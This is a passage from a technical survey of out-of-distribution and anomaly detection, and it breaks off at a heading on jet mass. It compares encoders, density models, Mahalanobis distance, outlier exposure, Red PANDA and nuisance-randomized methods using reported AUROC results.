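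DoSE also raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.064 to 0.973, but it reached only about 0.57 on CIFAR-100. With faces as the in-distribution data, it detected mirror-image faces with an AUROC of up to 0.985, though few operators would want those flagged. The statistics describe how the flow processes an image and may have little to do with what the image shows.

*Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) proposes choosing the statistics by what it calls the likelihood-path principle. Under this rule, the detector keeps the quantities from which a generative model calculates the likelihood. Recording every internal activation of the model would give too many numbers for a density model to handle, while the likelihood alone loses useful information. *Inference, Fast and Slow*, a later version of this work, describes the aim as keeping enough information for detection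 without so many dimensions that density estimation suffers.

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each image a mean and a spread for its code, and the decoder gives a mean and a spread for the rebuilt pixels. These four vectors specify the two Gaussian distributions, but they have many entries, so Huang and colleagues reduce them to three numbers: the reconstruction error, the norm of the code's mean vector and the norm of its spread vector.

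The choice rests on a geometric argument. Suppose an OOD image's pixels differ greatly from those of every in-distribution image. If the encoder gives it almost the same code as one of them, a smooth decoder will rebuild nearly the same picture from both codes. That picture resembles the in-distribution image, so the OOD image has a large reconstruction error. If the codes are far apart, the difference is visible in the codes.

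Huang and colleagues prove a version of this, but the guarantee depends on how smooth the encoder and decoder are, which is hard to measure. The final detector also keeps only the lengths of the code vectors. Two codes can be far apart and still have the same length, just as points in different directions from the origin had the same likelihood in the two-dimensional example.

The method scored up to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.62 against CIFAR-100, slightly better than DoSE, using a much smaller generative model. Three numbers are easy to model, but these three carry little information about whether a photograph shows a familiar kind of object. They are "sufficient" in that they specify the model's Gaussian distributions, which doesn't require them to capture the attributes an operator cares about.

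### Which attributes the encoder keeps

Ding and colleagues' tests show that the way an encoder is trained determines its summary of an image. MAE and DINO use the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet images, but their average AUROCs were 0.638 and 0.872. MAE has to preserve a lot of visual detail to fill in missing patches. Its features worked fairly well against textures (0.891) but did worse than guessing against species photographs (0.414).

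The encoder's training data also matter. In a test on medical images, tissue without tumours was in-distribution and tissue with tumours was OOD. DINO, trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.613, while Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, scored 0.894. Uni is a larger network than DINO, but another tissue encoder that is smaller than DINO still scored 0.815.

The choice of density model becomes less important with strong encoders. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared a single Gaussian with a detector based on a diffusion model, using three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. On ImageNet-200 against two near datasets, the Gaussian's average AUROC rose from 0.707 with the smallest encoder to 0.887 with the largest, and the diffusion detector's rose from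 0.614 to 0.882. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the Gaussian reached 0.970 and the diffusion detector 0.969 with the largest encoder. Barkley and colleagues first reduced all the images in the CIFAR-10 tests to the same resolution, so differences in original size can't explain this result.

But a stronger encoder is not better for every purpose. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) fitted the same kind of diffusion model to features from three encoders, including CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The in-distribution data was CIFAR-10. The last column uses CIFAR-10 photographs damaged by blur, noise and other corruptions.

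| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2's 0.569 is close to ideal for the dog-breed app, which should ignore blur, but it would be a dangerous failure for the patrol robot. ResNet-50 would be the better choice there. The average of 0.9635 on Ding and colleagues' benchmark would not help the robot's operator much, because all four of its OOD datasets change what the pictures show, so it rewards encoders that preserve information about content.

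Detection depends on the scoring method as well as the encoder. A nearest-neighbour detector using DINOv2 features scored 0.867 on the corrupted photographs, so the features still contained evidence of the damage. The diffusion likelihood was not very sensitive to that evidence.

Bhuyan uses all three encoders. For each one, the detector calculates how unusually low the image's likelihood is compared with in-distribution images, then uses the most extreme of the three results. This combination scored at least 0.94 on all three datasets in the table. It suits an operator who wants warnings about all these changes, but it would give the dog-breed app false alarms for blurry pictures.

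Bhuyan also offers a way to check an encoder before deployment without an OOD dataset. The operator blurs ordinary images, adds noise to them, and measures how far their average log-likelihood falls. Ranking six models by this fall gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on the corrupted photographs. Sensitivity to blur and noise may not predict sensitivity to weather or a faulty sensor, so Bhuyan recommends simulating the changes the operator expects.

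## Cats, dogs and trucks: when a classifier's features are the wrong summary

Many detectors use the features of the classifier they protect as their summary of the input. These features are already available, and training has removed much of the detail from them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this summary is usually wrong for the purpose. A classifier learns to tell its training classes apart, so it need not learn the features that would distinguish those classes from everything else.

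Li and colleagues want a detector to model only the relevant attributes. They imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and breeds are equally common within each species, a model of breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. Dogs then look more suspicious than cats because each dog breed is 100 times less probable than each cat breed. An operator who wants warnings about other animals and objects should model only "dog" and "cat". Li and colleagues add that the right representation may be hard to specify even for an operator who knows what should count as OOD.

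### Dogs with the features of cats

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy. They then used its features to detect dogs, scoring each image by its Mahalanobis distance, one of the most common scores for features. This needs the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. An image with features z gets the score

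S(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared deviations from the nearest class mean, each divided by that feature's variance. For example, if one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.1, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 4 to the score, while a deviation of 0.3 in the second adds 9.

The AUROC for dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Fur, for instance, is enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs have fur too. Training didn't reward the network for keeping the information that distinguishes dogs from cats. Its summary effectively has three values, and dogs get the value for "cat", so they don't look unusual.

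The classifier's confidence is no more reliable. Li and colleagues trained another small network to tell automobiles from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Confidence can also be low for in-distribution images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

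A stricter measure is the miss rate, often called FPR95. It is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a detector using the probability of the most likely label had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

Some researchers instead use epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having limited training data, to detect OOD inputs. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty would vanish with unlimited data, but OOD inputs would still exist. In their test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

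### Missing features and irrelevant features

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because they contain too much other information. Li and colleagues measured both effects on four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two vision transformers). The OOD datasets were ImageNet-OOD, textures and species photographs.

To measure how much the features missed, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from both in-distribution and OOD features. A real detector would not have the OOD examples. If the oracle's AUROC on new images is 0.90, they attribute the remaining 0.10 to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible.

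To measure the effect of irrelevant features, they applied principal component analysis to the in-distribution and OOD features together, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC on each OOD dataset. This selection also uses information that an operator lacks. Keeping only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

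Irrelevant features can make OOD detection much worse. Suppose an encoder has 100 features that are independent standard Gaussians on in-distribution images, and OOD images shift one of them by 3. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.97 when computed from the shifted feature alone, but about 0.67 when computed from all 100, because random variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift. However, a detector that kept only the shifted feature would have an AUROC of 0.5 on a second OOD dataset that shifts a different one.

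The same thing happened with real features. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions selected with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but substantially worsened detection of textures and species. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only in-distribution data, gave the transformers little or no improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance.

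The oracle's error is an estimate and may be too high, because a linear classifier can miss differences that other detectors would detect. In the earlier two-dimensional example, any linear oracle would score 0.5 on the wider Gaussian, while distance from the centre scores 0.8.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap between a linear classifier trained with OOD labels and detectors fitted only to normal data. Across 19 settings with text, documents and images, the labelled classifier scored between 0.87 and 1.00. The best detector usually scored 0.02 to 0.10 lower when the OOD inputs resembled the training data. It scored 0.29 lower for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, but only 0.001 lower for house numbers against CIFAR-10. Balachandran withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as OOD inputs get closer to the training data, because the correlation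 disappeared under an independent measure of closeness.

A large gap can also come from a badly constructed test. In one document benchmark, the network had trained on Balachandran's "OOD" class. The labelled classifier scored 1.000 and the audited detector 0.326. After Balachandran removed the class from training, the same detector scored 0.911.

### When a worse density model detects better

Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model with one Gaussian per class, so Li and colleagues could check whether a better fit improves detection. They started with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to ResNet-50's features of ImageNet and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. As they did so, the likelihood of in-distribution images fell and the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

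Balachandran's explanation is that Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions in which in-distribution features vary least. In the data Balachandran examined, the 10% of directions with the most variance contained on average 86% to 94% of the difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs, so the largest weights amplified noise. Making the weights more equal raised the AUROC by up to 0.08, although a minority of settings did slightly better with the original weights. Anthony and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their skin-lesion detector missed black ink.

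But low-variance directions are sometimes the useful ones. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only some of the directions. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, detection was best when the distance used mainly low-variance directions. So no single reweighting is likely to suit every encoder.

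Li and colleagues also got mixed results with other generative models. When they trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on celebrity faces, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 eventually fell as the likelihood of new faces improved. They also tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion transformer that denoises compressed codes of images instead of pixels. Its training loss worked fairly well as a score for species photographs but failed badly on textures. The model often reconstructed the textures accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

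Their simplest example has one dimension. In-distribution data come from N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data come from N(2,1). The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The best fit is μ = 0, but the AUROC approaches its maximum as μ goes to minus infinity. The table shows this for three values of μ and adds an out-distribution on the other side of 0.

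| Model's mean μ | Extra bits per in-distribution input | AUROC, OOD data from N(2,1) | AUROC, OOD data from N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −10 | 72 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The likelihood ratio between N(2,1) and N(0,1) increases with x, so the best possible score is x. The exact model ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so it also gives large negative values high outlier scores. A model centred far to the left of 0 ranks nearly all inputs by x, so its AUROC approaches the maximum.

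Li and colleagues conclude that fitting the in-distribution data conflicts with detecting OOD inputs, but the last column suggests a narrower conclusion. The badly fitted model does better only because someone placed its mean on the opposite side from the OOD data, and it fails if the OOD data are on the same side as its mean. The two goals also don't always conflict in practice. In Ding and colleagues' work, models that fit DINOv2 features better also detected OOD images better.

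Li and colleagues make a related objection, that typicality tests still require someone to choose what to measure. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is very atypical if we measure a point's length, but perfectly typical if we measure the average of its coordinates.

### Classifiers trained on a single domain

In the dog experiment, the unfamiliar class resembled a familiar one. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a classifier can also miss images that look nothing like its training data, if all of that data came from one domain. Suppose every training image is a chest X-ray and the labels are diseases. Knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help predict the disease, so a network that compresses its input can discard that information without predicting the disease less accurately.

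Their proof divides the input x into domain features x_d and class features x_y, which it assumes are independent. Training looks for a representation z that minimises

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The first term penalises information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label y. Consider the representations that keep everything relevant to the label. One that also depends on x_d takes more bits and predicts the label no better, so the minimum has I(x_d; z) = 0.

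Real networks compress less than this. For them, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can predict a variable from features that contain little information about it. For example, if the features contain 0.1 bits about which of two equally common domains an image belongs to, any rule that predicts the domain from those features will be wrong at least 32% of the time.

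The theorem concerns the training distribution, so it doesn't predict where a real network will map images from outside that distribution. Yang and colleagues tested this on 11 narrow datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, plant diseases and playing cards. They trained each classifier on two thirds of the classes. They used the remaining third as OOD inputs from the same domain, and digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and several sets of ordinary photographs as OOD inputs from other domains.

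The table gives average AUROCs for a small DINOv2 encoder over ten of the datasets. The eleventh, a collection of rock photographs, behaved differently.

| Features and score | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning, nearest neighbours | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, probability of the top label | 0.751 | 0.820 |
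| Fine-tuned DINOv2, Mahalanobis distance | 0.759 | 0.934 |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 0.739 | 0.990 |
| Domain filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 0.761 | 0.990 |

The first two rows use the same architecture and the same kind of score. Fine-tuning on one domain made the encoder better at detecting new classes and worse at detecting other domains. An AUROC of 0.934 requires the features to retain considerable information about the domain, so "collapse" is too strong a description of these averages.

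Individual cases can be much worse. A ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, with its top label's probability used to detect unfamiliar images, had an average miss rate of 53.0% across eight unrelated datasets and missed 96.1% of textures. The paper's abstract attributes the 53.0% to handwritten digits, but the detailed results give 38.2% for digits. For satellite images, the same method missed 49.8% of images from other domains but only 41.3% of images showing unseen kinds of land use.

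The remedy is to put a domain filter in front of the ordinary detector. The filter uses DINOv2 features, without fine-tuning, to measure how far an image lies from its neighbours in the training set. If the distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images fall below, the filter flags the image. Otherwise, the ordinary detector examines the classifier's own features. DINOv2 provides a summary suited to the domain and the classifier provides one suited to the class, and the table shows that the combination detects both kinds of change fairly well.

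The filter wrongly flags about 1% of normal images before the second detector runs. It also works poorly when the training set contains unusual images, such as a marble countertop among the rocks, because these push the threshold up. On the rock data, the filter followed by nearest neighbours still missed 52.5% of images from other domains. Requiring only 98% of training images to pass the filter reduced this to 27.9%.

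### A graph study that favours compression

In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) reach an apparently opposite conclusion about graphs. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper that has features, such as the words it contains, and links to other papers. The classifier predicts each paper's topic, and the detector looks for nodes with unfamiliar features, links or classes.

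Their method, TIDE, keeps the information about labels that features and links carry jointly. It drops what either carries alone, along with everything irrelevant to the labels. If a node has familiar features but unusual links, a classifier that relies on features alone will label it confidently, so a confidence-based detector will miss it. The joint information depends on how the features and links fit together, so it should reveal the mismatch.

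TIDE trains three networks at once, one on features and links together, one on features alone and one on links alone. The last two capture the information that the first should discard. Training penalises overlap between the three representations and compresses each with an objective like the one Yang and colleagues analyse. After training, the detector uses only the joint network and scores each input by its energy, which is higher when all of the network's raw outputs are low.

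On Twitch data, where the OOD graphs come from other regions, an earlier method scored 0.663. Adding compression raised this to 0.735, and the full method reached 0.897. On the citation network Cora, most of the gain came from compression, which raised the score from 0.912 to 0.952. The full method scored 0.956.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that compression makes a classifier more uncertain about OOD nodes than about normal ones. Its key inequality is that OOD nodes retain at least as much label-irrelevant information as normal nodes. This holds automatically once normal nodes retain none, and it doesn't by itself make the OOD predictions uncertain, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

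Compression can help in the graph tests and still cause the failures that Yang and colleagues describe. These tests mostly change features, links or classes that helped to predict the training labels, so a compressed representation can still respond to the change. But an image from another domain may differ mainly in attributes that never helped to predict the label, and compression can discard those attributes.

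### Broad pretraining

Li and colleagues agree that training on more varied data helps supply useful features that a narrow training task leaves out, but they found that progress on difficult OOD datasets was slow. They compared 12 networks, up to ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained as part of DINOv2. Even with ViT-G/14, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%. The best of six detectors performed much worse than the oracle, and using OOD data to select directions closed much of the gap. The best of four scores based on the classifier's outputs had a miss rate of 44.8% with ViT-G/14, compared with 77.4% with ResNet-50.

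Among 54 classifiers, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did unusually well on ImageNet-OOD without being much more accurate on ImageNet itself. As with ImageNet-O, the OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the images' classes.

Barkley and colleagues are more optimistic, because their Gaussian did well on features from their largest DINOv3 encoder without labels or fine-tuning. They saw a similar improvement with language models. On CLINC150, the test of unsupported requests to an assistant, a Gaussian scored 0.791 with features from the older model BERT and 0.903 with features from Qwen3-4B.

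Their Gaussian and diffusion-based detectors performed almost equally well with the largest encoders, but this doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' diagnosis. Both detectors use all the features, so irrelevant ones could impair both. Comparing them with an oracle would help settle the question.

Fine-tuning, even on varied data, can undo some of the benefit of broad pretraining. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that untuned DINOv2 clearly outperformed other pretrained vision models, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K worsened results on three of four OOD datasets. Janiak and colleagues found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors varies greatly with pretraining data and fine-tuning, and that a network's ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts how well it detects OOD inputs.

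### Outlier exposure

Another reply is to show the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed this method, outlier exposure, in 2018. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = average of CE(f(x), y) over in-distribution examples + α · average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here f(x) is the classifier's vector of label probabilities and u gives every label the same probability. CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the prediction is far from its target. The classifier therefore learns to label familiar inputs correctly and to give outliers equal probabilities for every label, with α setting the balance between the two. As *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) explains, the hope is that the classifier will learn cues that also work for outliers that were not in its training data.

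Training outliers seldom match the OOD inputs a system will meet in use, so researchers usually substitute a large, varied collection. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the text collection C4 as an example. In the likelihood-ratio view, such a collection is a proxy for the unknown out-distribution, and the method's success depends on how good a proxy it is.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a varied set of other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The classifier's accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% on familiar objects under covariate shifts such as blur, noise and fog. The dog-breed app has to label blurry dogs correctly, so better detection would not make up for this loss. *BootOOD* (2025) also raises concerns about lost accuracy,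 and adds that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions needed to detect closely related classes.

Training with a large set of outliers from the same source does not remove the problem. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trained a classifier on 100 ImageNet classes and used 800 others as outliers. Standard outlier exposure reached an average AUROC of 0.858, but its miss rate was 69.2%. The paper's variant had a lower miss rate, 63.6%, but also a lower AUROC, 0.808.

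The target u may be part of the difficulty. *AOE* (2026) argues that pushing every outlier towards equal label probabilities also removes differences between predictions that would help detection. It instead uses a softened version of the classifier's own prediction as the target.

Reported results can also be too optimistic if the training outliers resemble the test outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that a model can then memorise peculiarities of the test datasets, and its benchmark takes training and test outliers from separate groups of datasets.

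Li and colleagues tested how far such training generalises by giving a classifier an "anything else" class. Its two ordinary classes were keyboards and porcupines, and its examples of anything else were cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but it often failed to flag hamsters and mice as OOD.

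## Letting a person name the attributes to ignore

Broad pretraining and outlier exposure leave the choice of relevant attributes to whoever assembled the training data, but the operator often knows something about which attributes matter that the data can't show. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-violation detector whose training videos happen to show only women driving taxis and only men driving buses. The detector may well flag a woman driving a bus lawfully, because that combination is unusual. More footage from the same streets would not help. A person has to specify that running a red light matters and the driver's gender does not, because nothing in the footage indicates this.

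### How irrelevant attributes hide an anomaly

The alternative is to represent every attribute and flag anything unusual in any of them. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, use a toy model to show why this fails. It works like the earlier example in which 99 irrelevant features hid a shift in one, but with any number d of independent standard Gaussian attributes and a shift of Δ in the first. The detector knows the normal distribution exactly and flags low likelihoods, which here means flagging a large sum of squares x₁² + … + x_d². For normal inputs this sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), and the shift raises the mean by Δ². Measured in standard deviations, the anomaly stands out by

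Δ² / √(2d)

which shrinks as d grows. Reiss and colleagues prove that, at a fixed false-alarm rate, the hit rate falls towards the false-alarm rate, and that for large d the gap between them is proportional to 1/√d. With a shift of Δ = 3 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the numbers are:

| Attributes in the representation | Share of anomalies caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
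| 10,000 | 5.7% |

A representation has to include the attribute that reveals the anomaly, but every other attribute it includes makes that one harder to detect. Reiss and colleagues call a representation with too many irrelevant attributes over-expressive.

They found the same pattern in the Pima dataset, which describes patients by eight attributes such as glucose level, insulin and age. They fitted a nearest-neighbour detector to healthy patients and treated patients with diabetes as anomalies. When they added attributes in order of relevance, the AUROC rose until the fourth attribute and fell with each later one. To add attributes in the same order, an operator would already need to know what distinguishes patients with diabetes.

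Features from strong encoders can also hide simple anomalies. In another set of tests, Reiss and colleagues declared one value of an attribute normal, such as one facial expression, and treated all other values as anomalies. They compared a nearest-neighbour detector with a linear classifier that used the same features but had seen labelled anomalies. These are the AUROCs with DINO features:

| Attribute that defines the anomaly | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
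|---|---|---|
| Identity of a face | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

DINO's features clearly encode hair colour, but nothing makes the detector give it more weight than anything else in the picture. Li and colleagues measured a similar gap for ImageNet classifiers.

A larger encoder doesn't always detect less. In the toy model, an anomaly moves exactly one attribute by a fixed amount. If the anomaly moved every feature by the same amount, adding features would help, since Δ² would grow in proportion to d. Something like this may explain why Barkley and colleagues got better results from larger DINOv3 encoders when the anomalies were new kinds of object.

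Guidance can also make detection worse if the person chooses the wrong attribute. Reiss and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder to classify one labelled attribute of the normal images, to focus its features on that attribute. On synthetic pictures of cars, the average AUROC was 0.762 with unmodified ImageNet features, 0.833 when the chosen attribute was relevant and 0.643 when it was not. For detecting unfamiliar faces, the AUROC was 0.975 with unmodified features, 0.999 when the chosen attribute was the person's identity and 0.728 when it was the angle of the head.

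Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, concludes that no single encoder can suit every anomaly-detection task, and that only prior knowledge of the task overcomes this limit. For security cameras, a person might know that anomalies appear in the type of object, its speed or a person's pose. A detector built on just those three attributes achieved the best results on three popular video datasets. For a tray that should hold two screws, two washers and two nuts, it helps to know that the mix of parts matters, regardless of their order. Hoshen expects such knowledge to be common in industry, where engineers know how their systems fail, and scarce in scientific discovery. For example, nobody could have specified in advance that the relevant attribute of Fleming's Petri dishes was a bacteria-free patch around some mould.

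### Red PANDA

In Cohen and colleagues' method, the operator only has to name an attribute to ignore and give its value for every training image, all of which are normal. The method then trains an encoder to drop that attribute and keep everything else. Sometimes the values are already recorded, such as which camera took each picture. An existing model can often supply them too. For example, CLIP labelled shoe images as photographs or sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

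Training starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whose features contain a lot of information about the nuisance. Let f(x) be the encoder's code for image x, n the image's nuisance value, and sim the cosine similarity between two codes. The training loss has three parts.

1. The contrastive loss is log Σ exp(sim(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))), where the sum covers only pairs with the same nuisance value, nᵢ = nⱼ. Reducing it pushes codes apart within each group, so each group tends to spread evenly over the same sphere. If photographs and sketches both do this, a code no longer reveals which of them it came from.
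2. The augmentation loss is −sim(f(A₁(x)), f(A₂(x))), where A₁ and A₂ are slight alterations such as blur or stronger contrast. It keeps the codes of two versions of one image close together, which discourages the encoder from scattering codes at random.
3. The reconstruction loss measures how badly a second network, the generator, rebuilds x from f(x) and n. The generator receives the nuisance value separately, so the code has to hold all the other information about the image but has no need to hold n.

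Restricting the contrastive loss to pairs within a group is essential, because an ordinary contrastive loss also pushes photographs away from sketches, which the model can do most easily by encoding the difference between them.

After training, the detector compares each new image's code with the codes of the training images and flags the image if its nearest neighbour is too dissimilar. This is a rough density estimate on the remaining attributes.

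Matching the groups' distributions doesn't guarantee that a code means the same thing in each group. An encoder could give a red car facing left the same code as a blue car facing right, and both groups would still fill the sphere evenly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that in practice the codes often have the same meaning across groups.

To test the method, they withheld some harmless combinations of object and nuisance value from training. They called these pseudo-anomalies, and the detector should accept them. In Cars3D, a set of synthetic car images, the nuisance is the camera angle. Five car models never appear in training and are the true anomalies. For each angle, one other model is left out at that angle only, so its image at that angle is a pseudo-anomaly. SmallNORB shows objects such as animals and trucks, again with camera angle as the nuisance. In Edges2Shoes,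 the nuisance is whether the image is a photograph or a sketch. Slippers are the true anomalies, and photographs of sandals and sketches of boots are the pseudo-anomalies.

| Dataset and features | Anomalies vs all normal images | Pseudo-anomalies vs familiar images (ideal 0.5) | Anomalies vs pseudo-anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, unmodified ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.564 | 0.916 |
| Cars3D, Red PANDA | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
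| SmallNORB, unmodified ImageNet | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
| SmallNORB, Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
| Edges2Shoes, unmodified ImageNet | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
| Edges2Shoes, Red PANDA | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

On SmallNORB, Red PANDA improves on earlier methods mainly by reducing false alarms. The strongest earlier method nearly matched it at separating anomalies from normal images overall (0.948 against 0.953), but gave pseudo-anomalies much higher anomaly scores than familiar images (AUROC 0.870). Shoes are harder because a photograph and a sketch of the same boot have so little in common. Red PANDA is the only method that detects slippers reasonably well, but it still gives pseudo-anomalies high anomaly scores, even more so than the unmodified features do.

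These datasets are synthetic or carefully curated, and Cohen and colleagues expect worse results on ordinary photographs. They also expect problems when the groups have little in common, for example if nearly every sketch shows a boot and nearly every photograph shows a sandal. Making both groups fill the sphere would then give boots and sandals the same codes.

### Why it is easier to say what to ignore

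Anomalies are unexpected, so a list of what may go wrong is bound to have gaps. Traffic violations alone include speeding, failing to yield and parking in a fire lane. A list of attributes to ignore can be short and still useful. The operator may have legal or moral reasons to exclude race or gender, or may know that a camera moved. If this list is incomplete, the detector still raises some false alarms it would have raised without the list, whereas an incomplete list of relevant attributes makes it miss anomalies.

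Suppose that 99 of the 100 attributes in the toy model are irrelevant. Naming the relevant one raises the share of anomalies caught from 16% to 85%, but naming a single irrelevant one to ignore leaves it at about 16%. Removing a nuisance attribute makes a large difference only if it accounts for much of the variation, as camera angle does in SmallNORB.

### A nuisance that predicts the label

Some nuisances are hard to remove because they correlate with the classes the system is supposed to recognise. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, with most birds on the matching background. A classifier can score well by relying mainly on the background. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) describes how this affects detectors, since a boat on water may be confidently classified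 as a waterbird.

The remedy is nuisance-randomized distillation. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, 2021) introduced it to make classifiers reliable when spurious correlations change. One of its first uses was predicting pneumonia from chest X-rays, where the nuisance was the parts of the image outside the lungs. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) adapted it for detectors.

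The first step is to reweight the training images to break the correlation between the class y and the nuisance z. Each image gets the weight p(y)/p(y | z). Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half are landbirds, and 90% of each kind are on the matching background. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. After weighting, each of the four combinations of bird and background makes up a quarter of the data, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

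Reweighting is enough for detectors that use a classifier's output, such as its confidence. Detectors that use features can still fail because the features may describe the background, so a boat on water would partly match the waterbirds. Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the mutual information between z and the combination of features and class. They measure it on the reweighted data because, on the original data, any feature that identifies waterbirds also predicts water, so the penalty would remove the features needed to classify the birds.

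Requiring only that the features be independent of z, rather than the features and the class jointly, would be too weak. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, the class y and z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs have y between −1 and 0. Let the single feature be y + z, minus 1 if the sum exceeds 1. This feature is independent of z for in-distribution inputs, but half of the OOD inputs have feature values between 0 and 1, the same range as in-distribution inputs. The feature r = y would separate OOD from in-distribution inputs perfectly. Including the class in the independence requirement rules out the first feature, because it varies with z once y is fixed.

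On Waterbirds with a moderate correlation, reweighting raised the AUROC for birdless pictures of water and land from 0.821 to 0.869. Five other methods meant to make classifiers robust to changing conditions scored between 0.811 and 0.829. The penalty generally helped Mahalanobis distance in the same kind of test, but it can damage the classifier's own output. With a strong correlation and a detector that used the probability of the top label, reweighting alone raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.915 to 0.963, but adding the penalty lowered it to 0.698.

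The penalty also removed only some of the background information from the features. Another model could still predict the background from them with an AUROC of 0.74, down from 0.92. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that removing more would improve detection further.

### Jet mass at the Large Hadron Collider

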